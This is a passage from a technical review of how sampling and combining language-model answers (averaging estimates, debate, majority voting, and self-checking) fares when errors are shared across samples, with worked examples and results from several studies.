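If every estimate moves by the same amount, the mean moves by that amount too. The same is true of many other ways of combining estimates, including the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme estimates before averaging. Suppose the shared error is 2 and three samples have residuals of −0.2, 0 and 0.5, so their errors are 1.8, 2 and 2.5. The median is off by 2 + 0 and the mean by 2 + 0.1. Any rule of this kind leaves the shared error of 2 in the result and affects only how the residuals are combined.

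μ² + A is a lower bound for the mean. Fortuna and Bertalanič infer that it holds for every such rule, but a median can get below it if the residuals are skewed. Suppose nine samples in ten are exactly right and the tenth is ten orders of magnitude too high. The model's mean error on the item is then 1, while the median error of a large team is 0, because the median of the residuals is −1 and cancels the shared error. Whether this matters in practice depends on the data, and the study reports its team results for both the mean and the median.

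### What teams of thirty gained

The study tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 questions from the realFP collection. The true values ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. The models answered in teams of 2 to 30 copies, in up to three runs, at a temperature of 0.4. The copies gave 2.51 million answers before communicating with each other, or about 350 per question for most models.

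The questions were hard for these models. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of single answers were within a factor of about three (half an order of magnitude) of the truth, and 30% to 63% were off by a factor of more than a hundred. One answer was off by 142 orders of magnitude. The main measure of accuracy is the average absolute error, with each error capped at 5 so that such cases don't dominate.

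Within a run on a fixed question, the residuals of two teammates were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032 across the models. Across questions, two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which is also the median item-level share. At that correlation, a team of thirty is equivalent to 1.10 independent samples.

Qwen3-8B at first seemed to be an exception, because the residuals of its teammates on the same question had a correlation of up to 0.65. Some of its runs had used an older version of the prompt, and each version shifted the answers differently. Measuring residuals within each run removed the correlation. As with items and trainings, an effect that is constant for a fixed prompt looked like dependence when the prompt varied.

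Teams of thirty had a median of 1.7% less error than a single answer, and 5.4% less for the model that gained most. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each sampled error a random plus or minus sign to find out how much averaging could have reduced the error if the answers had not shared it. This keeps the size of each error but makes the errors unbiased on every question. Teams of thirty built from these errors had 74% to 79% less error than a single answer.

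The most accurate of the fifteen models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, had an average error of 1.69 orders of magnitude for one answer and 1.60 for a team of thirty. If the signs of the errors had been random, the team's average error would have been 0.41. Teams assembled at random from a model's separate answers to the same question did almost exactly as well as the real teams, which confirmed that the copies had not influenced each other.

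With an item-level share of 0.906, averaging can remove at most 9.4% of the variance, but the absolute error fell by much less because noise around a large shared error makes some answers better and others worse by similar amounts. If the shared error is 2 and the samples' errors are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, their average absolute error is 2, and the error of the samples' mean is also 2.

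Combining by the median gave similar results, with a typical gain of 1.0% and a maximum of 5.6%. For 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, the item-level share was 0.887, and teams of thirty again gained a median of 1.0% from the geometric mean.

A third set had only 15 questions, all about the number of objects in a container. Its figures are therefore rough, but it produced the only large gain in the study. The error of gpt-oss-20b fell by 21.7% with the geometric mean and by 35.5% with the median. The model's item-level share on these questions was only 0.19, so most of the variance was sampling noise that a team could remove.

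### Debate, mixed teams and labelled questions

After the first round, the copies in each team twice read each other's answers and revised their own. Their estimates moved closer together but little closer to the truth. In teams of five, the typical spread of the middle half of the estimates shrank by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. The median change in the item-level variance A was −0.9%.

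The average error was 2.281 for a single answer, 2.251 for the combined first-round answers of five copies, and 2.233 after debate. The whole procedure reduced the error by 2.1% and generated fifteen times as much text. Debate made the combined answer significantly better for eight models and worse for four.

In a second collection of answers from the same models, Fortuna and Bertalanič also had copies revise their estimates without seeing anyone else's. Between the first and third rounds, the team's error fell by 0.029 without peers and by 0.021 with them, a difference small enough to be chance. So the small gain probably came from having two more attempts rather than from the exchange. The agreement did come from the peers, since the spread fell by 78% with them and nearly doubled without them. The copies in this collection had instructions that consensus was not the goal and that they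 should not drift towards the group.

In the debates, a software fault caused some numbers in scientific notation to be misread, so in 22.5% of the single-model teams at least one copy received a wrong value for another copy's answer. Leaving those teams out did not change the results on realFP. The fault was more common in debates between different models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about those debates.

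To test combining different models without debate, they tried all 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five of the fifteen models. A mixed team of the five models closest in accuracy had 6.6% less error than those models' single-model teams had on average. This reduction is about four times what a typical model gained from a team of five copies. But the mixed team was not reliably better than a team made up only of its best member, and none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of gpt-oss-20b alone. When the median was used to combine the estimates, one mixture was significantly better than the gpt-oss-20b team.

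Mixing models helped so little because they tended to err in the same direction. Each of the fifteen models, on average, overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. Even with this trend removed, the average errors of two different models on a question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59 across questions, so thirty such answers would be worth about 1.65 independent answers, compared with 1.10 for thirty answers from one model.

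Among mixtures of five, the team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were, and hardly at all on how strongly their errors correlated. But the gap between the best and worst models in the study was large, and correlation could matter more when models are more evenly matched.

In the last approach, Fortuna and Bertalanič used the answer key for nine tenths of the questions to fit a straight line that predicted the logarithm of the true value from a model's average estimate. They then applied the line to the remaining tenth. For teams of thirty, this typically raised the total gain over a single answer from 1.5% to 4.3%, and to 12.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The increase came from removing the overall bias μ. The item-level variance A hardly changed, because the correction depends only on the estimate. Two questions with the same estimate get the same correction, even if the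 model is far too high on one and far too low on the other.

The models tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Stretching the estimates apart would counter this tendency, but the fitted line compressed them further. Estimates with such large item-level errors predict the truth poorly, and the best line for a poor predictor stays closer to the average.

### Changing the model's answers instead of adding more

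If averaging doesn't remove the item-level error, the alternative is to change how the models answer. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models more than quadrupled the spread of the estimates but changed the error of teams of ten by at most about 1%.

Giving each model in a mixed team of five a different estimation method, such as bracketing the answer or comparing it with a known quantity, reduced error by 4.6% and item-level variance by 10%. The improvement was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tested six prompt changes.

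Another prompt change shows why a lower correlation over items doesn't prove that a team is better. The models listed the factors of their estimate and left the multiplication to a calculator. The item-level share fell from 0.56 to 0.19 because the answers had become far more variable, and the proportion that were off by more than a factor of a hundred rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The main problem had been bad factors rather than arithmetic, and the product of several bad factors can be further from the truth than a single bad guess.

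The largest improvement came from skipping one of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which reduced the team's error by about 11% and the item-level variance by a similar proportion. Every copy skipped the same layer, so the change worked by altering their shared error rather than by making the copies differ. The test was exploratory and used one model and 150 questions.

### Small models, short answers and a fallible answer key

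None of the fifteen models is close to the best of 2026. Eleven have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and two of the four larger ones ran in a compressed form. All fifteen answered with their thinking modes off and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The share of 0.906 describes only these models on these questions, and it was lower on the study's own counting questions.

Longer reasoning could change how much of the error is shared and how much is noise, but it is unclear in which direction. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning, and also in attempts that ran longer than usual for the same question. Averaging would then remove a larger share of the error. But when they allowed the models more reasoning, the share of variance fell slightly in every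 model except Sonnet 4. Their tasks had fixed options or software tests, so the results may not carry over to open-ended estimates.

The answer key may contain errors. A wrong entry shifts every model's recorded error on that question by the same amount, so it becomes part of the item-level error, as a mistake shared by every model would. Among the 529 questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič found 29 on which the models agreed with each other but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. They could check four of these independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

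Removing all 29 reduced the typical average error per question by 5.3%, so the errors found this way account for only a small part of the total. The search could not detect a wrong entry if the models disagreed with each other on that question or happened to agree with the key.

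## Majority voting over one model's samples

Averaging can make a slightly wrong numerical estimate more accurate. A vote on a multiple-choice question returns one of the sampled answers unchanged, and each answer is either right or wrong, so its error is 0 or 1. A model's expected error on a question is then its probability of answering wrongly. With this scoring, disagreement between samples no longer guarantees that combining them helps.

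### Why disagreement can help or hurt

Suppose three of five samples for the gem problem give 595 and two give 385, so the vote returns 595. If the true total is 595, a sample picked at random from the five has a 40% chance of being wrong, and voting reduces that to zero. If the true total is 385, voting raises the chance of error by the same 40 percentage points, from 60% to 100%.

The samples disagree by the same amount in both cases. For squared error, the gain from averaging equals the spread of the estimates, whatever the true value is. Wood and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, the gain depends on which answer is correct, whatever rule is used to combine them.

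Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* defines bias and variance in the same way for every measure of error, then works out how the error depends on them. Several researchers had previously tried to define the two for right-or-wrong answers so that they would add up to the error. In Domingos's definitions, the central answer is the one that differs least, on average, from all the answers the model might give. This is the mean for squared error and the most common answer for right-or-wrong scoring. Bias is the error of the central answer, and variance is the average error of the model's answers when scored against the central answer instead of the truth.

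Domingos averaged over training sets, but the definitions also work when only the tokens vary. On one item:

- The bias B is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong.
- The variance V is the probability that a sample differs from the most common answer.

Let the variance V be the probability that a sample differs from the most common answer. If the most common answer is right, a sample is wrong exactly when it differs, so the expected error is V. If the most common answer is wrong and only two answers are possible, every sample that differs is right, so the expected error is 1 − V and more variance means less error. With more than two possible answers, a sample that differs from a wrong most common answer can also be wrong. If a fraction q of the differing samples are right, the expected error is 1 − qV.

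A vote over very many samples returns the most common answer every time, so it has no variance and its error is B. On items whose most common answer is right, voting lowers the error from V to 0. On the other items, it raises the error from 1 − qV to 1 because it discards the occasional correct samples.

Domingos used this asymmetry to explain why decision trees often classify well even though small changes in the training data greatly alter their predictions. Their variance lowers accuracy on some items and raises it on others. The condition B = 0 had also appeared in Leo Breiman's earlier work on bagging, a method that trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Breiman showed that bagging makes a learner nearly optimal on items where the learner's most common answer is already the best one.

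### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a large jury can be almost certain to reach the right verdict even if each juror does only slightly better than a coin toss. The theorem concerns a choice between two alternatives and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, has two premises:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than ½.
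- Independence: whether some voters are right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

If voters are independent and each is right with probability p above ½, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. With p = 0.7, it is 0.784 for three voters and 0.837 for five. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, since the share of right votes approaches p, which is more than ½. If p is below ½, the same argument shows that the probability of a right majority approaches 0. With p = 0.4, it is 0.352 for three voters and 0.317 for five.

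The number of voters needed for a reliable majority depends on how far p is from ½. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives an upper bound of exp(−2n(p − ½)²) on the probability of a wrong majority among n competent voters. By this bound, about 60 voters guarantee 99% reliability if p = 0.7, but about 920 are needed for the same guarantee if p = 0.55.

Voters who never communicate can still violate the independence premise. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar will mislead many of them together. Holding the shared circumstances fixed can restore independence, but the competence premise must then hold in all circumstances, including misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises.

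The same tension applies to samples from one model. They are independent on a fixed item, but the model is usually wrong on some items. Over a whole set of items, the model may be right more than half the time, but the samples' errors are then correlated.

Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that, even if every juror interprets evidence well, a larger jury only becomes more certain to reach the verdict that the shared evidence supports. That evidence can be misleading, for example if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

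Aksu proves a similar limit for any voters who share causes of error. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that circumstances make each voter right less than half the time. For yes-or-no answers from one model, this limit is the share of questions that the model is more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

Error correlation alone does not determine this limit. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on half of a set of yes-or-no items and 0.6 on the other half. Across the whole set, the errors of any two samples have a correlation of 0.12, so the samples are worth at most about eight effective votes. A majority vote over enough samples would still get every item right, because the model is more likely to be right than wrong on each one.

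### What a vote over many samples converges to

When an item has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows more generally that, as samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. The vote therefore converges to the model's most probable answer, and its accuracy converges to the share of items for which that answer is right.

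Coverage, the share of items on which at least one sample is right, has a different limit. If each sample is right with probability p, at least one of n independent samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero, even if the right answer is too rare to win a large vote.

Consider a set made up of three types of item:

- Type A, 60% of the items: the model gives the right answer with probability 0.7 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.3.
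- Type B, 20%: the right answer has probability 0.4 and a single rival has 0.6.
- Type C, 20%: the right answer has probability 0.4 and six rivals have 0.1 each.

The table gives the probability that the vote is right, with ties broken at random, and the coverage of the whole set.

| | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Type B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0 |
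| Type C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Vote, all items | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coverage, all items | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 |

Voting raises accuracy from 0.58 to a limit of 0.80. In Domingos's terms, it removes a variance of 0.3 on type A and 0.6 on type C, which adds 0.18 and 0.12 to accuracy, and a variance of 0.4 on type B, which subtracts 0.08. Accuracy is slightly higher at 25 samples than in the limit, because the vote already gets nearly all type A and C items right and still occasionally gets a type B item right by chance, which becomes rarer with more samples.

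A single sample is equally accurate on types B and C, but the vote ends up always wrong on type B and always right on type C. If all the items with a probability of 0.4 were type B, the vote's accuracy would converge to 0.6, barely better than a single sample's. If they were all type C, it would converge to 1. In both cases, single-sample accuracy would be 0.58 and the error correlation over items would be 0.09. Neither figure can be used to predict the vote's accuracy, because neither depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

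### Right answers that the vote does not return

Bay and Yearick compared coverage with majority voting on answers that other researchers had collected. One collection contained 10,000 answers per question from two Llama 3 models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 77% of the 8-billion-parameter model's samples were right. Its coverage reached 100%, but majority voting levelled off at 87%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 93% for one sample, 97% for majority voting and 100% for coverage.

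The gap was larger for a weaker model on harder problems. Another collection held 256 answers by Llama 3.2 1B to each of 500 competition problems. About 27% of single samples were right. Majority voting reached 45% accuracy after about 64 samples and hardly changed afterwards, while coverage rose to 88%. So on about 43% of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once, but it wasn't the most common answer.

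The vote was limited by the probabilities that the model gave to the different answers on each problem, not by dependence between the samples. The samples came from five separate sessions with the same model and settings. If the samples in a session had shared an error beyond the problem's difficulty, the success rate on a problem would have varied between sessions by more than chance. Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation within an item at 0.0007, compared with 0.40 across items, the same pattern as in the numerical estimates.

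Majority voting got 45% of the problems right, but the right answer received more than half the votes on only 20%. On the other 25%, as on the type C items, the right answer won with less than half the votes because the wrong answers were scattered over so many values that no single one received more.

Voting works well when wrong answers differ from one another, as Wang and colleagues assumed they would when they proposed self-consistency. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over six values, the right answer needs slightly more than a seventh of the votes to win. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the right answer needs more than half.

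Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, equals accuracy only if something can pick the right answer out of the samples, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker. Without such a check, coverage can be misleading, especially for multiple-choice questions, because ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

How many samples to draw therefore depends on their use. Bay and Yearick recommend a few dozen for a vote, but more are useful if an external check will search them for a right answer. Coverage grows more slowly as more samples are drawn, though, because the problems still unsolved are mostly ones the model rarely gets right.

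*Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* proposes Blend-ASC, a method that sets the number of answers sampled for each question during sampling and draws more for difficult ones. Extra votes are most useful when the right answer leads narrowly. In Aksu's bound for several possible answers, the number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the right answer's lead in probability over the next most likely answer, so a lead of 0.05 requires 36 times as many samples as a lead of 0.3. If a wrong answer leads, extra samples make the vote more likely to return it.

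### A test where voting harmed most questions

Majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Each model answered every question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of one sample.

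| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy more often than it raised it, but the losses were typically smaller than the gains. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, the right answer has a probability below 0.5, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. If the right answer is the most likely of four options, its probability is above 0.25, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest loss in the data was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

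Bahuguna had predicted from 47 of the questions that voting would harm at least a third of the other 151. It harmed 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. On those 151 questions, Qwen's average accuracy did not improve.

With the answer key, one could choose the best number of samples for each question, taking a single sample on some and a large vote on others. This would have brought Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%, but that figure is too optimistic because the same samples were used to choose the number and to measure the result. Bahuguna tried two rules that needed no answer key, one based on agreement between the first few samples. Neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points compared with always using 64 votes.

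Another idea is to give confident samples more weight. When Qwen wrote its answer letter, Bahuguna measured how much more probable that letter was than the next-best one. Over the whole test, 82% of right samples exceeded a high threshold, compared with 76% of wrong ones. But Bahuguna detected no difference between right and wrong samples of the same question. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, its letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next-best letter.

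Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has determined the answer before the model writes the letter. If so, the letter's probability is a poor guide to which of several conflicting samples to trust. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that weighted votes did about as well as a plain count.

The share of questions harmed applies to weak models on a test designed to be hard. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPQA's wrong options are meant to be plausible. A model that gets most of these questions right would have fewer questions on which a wrong answer is the most common. Bahuguna also tried to test three models that reason at length, but one was unavailable on the hosting service and the others often reached the output limit before answering.

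### How much agreement on a wrong answer needs explaining

When a vote is wrong, the winning answer often has many votes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked whether independent samples could produce so much agreement. They had several runs per question, each a vote over 32 or 50 samples. For every run with a wrong vote, they estimated the probability of each answer from the other runs on that question. They then simulated independent samples with these probabilities and kept the simulations in which the vote was also wrong. If the simulated winners have as large a share of the votes as the real ones, the model's fixed preference among answers to each question is enough to explain the agreement.

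For five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulations reproduced nearly all the agreement on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers. For three sizes of GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. When Zhang and colleagues instead spread GPT-4.1's wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, the simulations reproduced 34% to 55% of the agreement, so the models' preference for particular wrong answers accounted for much of it.

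The two groups of models may differ only because their answers were collected differently. Zhang and colleagues sampled the open-weight models using a fixed procedure, but the GPT-4.1 answers came from an earlier study in which 53 graduate students each wrote their own prompts. When a prompt shifts the model's preferences, samples from the same run are more alike than one would expect from the other runs, as happened with Qwen3-8B's numerical estimates.

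Simulations that let the preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME. This is consistent with an effect of the prompts, but the data cannot distinguish that from a difference between the models.

### Longer texts and more varied prompts

A model can also make the same mistake repeatedly because of how it reads its input. Many models use information less reliably when it appears in certain parts of a long text, such as the middle. If the relevant passage is there, every sample is likely to miss it. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on seven collections of long documents. Combining eight samples significantly improved results for only 3 of the 56 pairs of model and collection.

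That result is weaker evidence about voting than it first appears, because only the multiple-choice collection used a majority vote. On six of the collections, GPT-4o chose the best of the eight samples, since summaries and free-form answers cannot be tallied. The eight samples were also drawn at a temperature of 1.0, while the baseline used greedy decoding. Some of the losses may therefore come from noisier samples or a poor choice among them.

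If samples repeat a mistake because they use similar reasoning, prompts that suggest different methods might help. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition for AI systems with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system made eight attempts at each problem with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and took a vote that gave confident attempts somewhat more weight. With the same prompt for all eight attempts, it solved an average of 39.3 problems per run over 21 runs (standard deviation 1.7).

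Three other prompts told the model to begin with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem before solving it. Two mixtures that kept more of the original prompt scored 40 each, and an equal mixture of all four prompts scored 38. The three new prompts scored 37, 39 and 36 when each was used alone for all eight attempts. A further prompt, which asked for code first, first scored 41, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

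The mixtures showed no clear benefit. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but the differences in score are too close to the ordinary variation between runs to establish that. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which averaged 31.0 with the same number of attempts, had a much larger effect.

Nitarach argues that a temperature of 1.0 already makes the attempts differ, leaving no correlation for new prompts to remove, and reports negative correlations within all 19 problems for which the calculation was possible. However, the formula estimates both the success rate and the correlation from the same N votes, so it always gives −1/(N − 1), which is −0.143 for eight votes, regardless of how the model behaves. The negative values are therefore not evidence for the explanation, although attempts sampled separately with one prompt should be independent on a fixed problem.

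A different prompt can improve the vote only if it changes which answer gets the most votes. It might do so by making the right answer more common or by spreading the wrong samples across different answers. If it only replaces good attempts with worse ones, it makes the vote less reliable.

The competition's organisers estimated that gpt-oss-120b would solve about 45.5 of the problems at least once in twenty attempts. That is about six more than it solved on average by majority vote over eight attempts, partly because twenty attempts are more likely than eight to include a right answer. Nitarach suggests running code to test each candidate answer against the problem's conditions, but did not try it.

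## Asking the model to judge its own answer

A vote can only return an answer that the model already tends to give. In a self-check, the model answers a different question, so it might reject a wrong answer even on an item that it usually gets wrong. In the gem problem sample that reached 385, the model halved the 140 rubies instead of doubling them. Solving the problem again would mean reading every clause and redoing every calculation, whereas a checker can compare the specific claim of 70 emeralds with the statement that there are twice as many emeralds as rubies. The checker may still repeat the misreading.

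### The accuracy of accepted answers

Let s be the share of answers that are right, t the rate at which the check accepts right answers, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A share st of all answers is then both right and accepted, and a share (1 − s)f is wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore

st/(st + (1 − s)f)

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly (s = 0.7) and accepts 90% of its right answers when it checks them (t = 0.9) accepts 63 right answers. If it also accepts 30% of its 30 wrong answers (f = 0.3), it accepts 9 wrong ones, and the accuracy of the accepted answers is 63/72 = 0.875. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers (f = 0.8), it accepts 24 of them, and the accuracy is 63/87 = 0.724, barely better than the 0.7 it would get without checking.

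The odds that an accepted answer is right are s/(1 − s) × t/f, so the check multiplies the original odds by t/f. That factor is 3 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. A check that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a factor of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged however strict it is.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier gain as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus s. The gain is 0.175 in the first case and 0.024 in the second. The paper warns against judging a checker by how many of its verdicts are correct. The checker with f = 0.8 gives a correct verdict on 69% of answers, while one that accepts everything is correct on 70% and has a gain of zero.

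Checkers can also reject too many right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In another test, a specialised model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With s = 0.7, these rates would give accuracies of about 0.85 and 0.99 among accepted answers. But the wrong answers in the second test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

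The formula describes accepting or rejecting each answer once. If the model instead resamples until an answer passes, the formula must be applied to each item separately. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the items right and the other half wrong, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Checking each answer once raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 0.5 to 0.75. Resampling until an answer passes leaves it at 0.5, because every attempt on the second half is wrong and one is eventually accepted.

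### What repeating the check removes

If the checker accepts wrong answers at a rate of f = 0.3, every wrong answer might have a 30% chance of passing each time, or three in ten might always pass and the rest never. Requiring three acceptances in a row lowers f to 0.027 in the first case and leaves it at 0.3 in the second. Repeating the check reduces only the errors that vary from one run to the next.

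Repeating the check can even make the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose the model always gives the same verdict on a given wrong answer, but each right answer has an independent 90% chance of passing each check. Requiring three acceptances then lowers t from 0.9 to 0.729 but leaves f at 0.3, so the accuracy of the accepted answers drops from 0.875 to 0.850.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of strict repeated checks on mathematical proofs. Three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, each judged 300 proofs eight times. One was the general release, and the other two had extra training on proofs, one by reinforcement learning (RL) and the other by imitating worked examples (SFT). Three models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as a jury and supplied the answer key, so it can also be wrong.

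| Checker | Full-score judgments required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The general release passed nearly a third of the wrong proofs in all eight judgments. If every wrong proof had the same chance of passing, that chance would be about 87% per judgment. More likely, some wrong proofs pass almost every time and others rarely do. One proof received full marks in all 24 judgments, although it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and its result has a counterexample.

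Moshkov and colleagues chose the 16-of-16 rule for their system even though it rejects many correct proofs. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search for a better one, while a correct proof that is rejected stays in the pool and can still be submitted.

### A model's own answers and other models' answers

Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. They tested 37 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine sets of questions covered mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. Each checker wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

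Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from checking answers from other families. Better solvers were also more accurate checkers overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family. They accepted slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families. Training for reasoning had a similar effect on the Qwen3 models. It raised their solving accuracy by 35.4% on average and made them better at checking other families' answers, but reduced their gains from checking their own.

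One explanation is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A phrase count cannot show whether the models actually checked anything, but if they did, a second check would have fewer easy mistakes left to find.

Part of the difference between self-checking and checking across families is probably arithmetic. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a check raises accuracy by 0.25 for a solver that is right half the time, but by only 0.06 for one that is right 90% of the time. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is strong, whereas its checks across families include weaker solvers. The gains could therefore differ even if the checker were equally good at both. This wouldn't explain the higher rate of accepting wrong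 answers, but that may be because a strong solver's remaining errors are harder to spot.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities. Six small models that can read images answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After controlling for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each model's errors were to all checkers, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the checker's own. A checker that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

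On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the question again helped little, because the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. The new solution is another sample from the same model, so it has the same shared error.

Asking a narrower question worked better. When the fresh solution disagreed with the original answer, the model wrote down the smallest visible difference between the two, such as which side of the body a finding was on. Another run then examined the image for that feature alone, without seeing either answer. This procedure withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. It missed most of the errors, but it was selective, whereas replacing the image with a similar one was not.

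### Errors that recur in every sample

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, resampling won't reveal the error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether other signals can. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

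The study compared four ways of detecting errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Three of them use the probability of the answer's text, the model's own judgment of its answer, and the agreement among sampled answers. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table averages the results over the four models and two datasets, one of science questions and one of trivia. The probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

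| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-check | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Agreement falls to chance on these errors by definition, since they were selected for perfect agreement. The self-check is worse at catching errors that the model always repeats, but at 0.66 it still does better than chance, so it contains some information about shared errors that no number of votes could provide.

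For the last row, a second model read the first model's answer, and a second probe was trained on the resulting activity in that model. The final score was a weighted mean of the two probes' scores. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, with both probes trained on the same science dataset, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from another family, raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. A second model can help without being better than the first, although the larger one helped more. All these probes need an answer key for training.

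Tan and colleagues tried a second model because self-consistent errors seemed specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That criterion is strict, though, because a question would not count as an overlap if Llama gave the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples.

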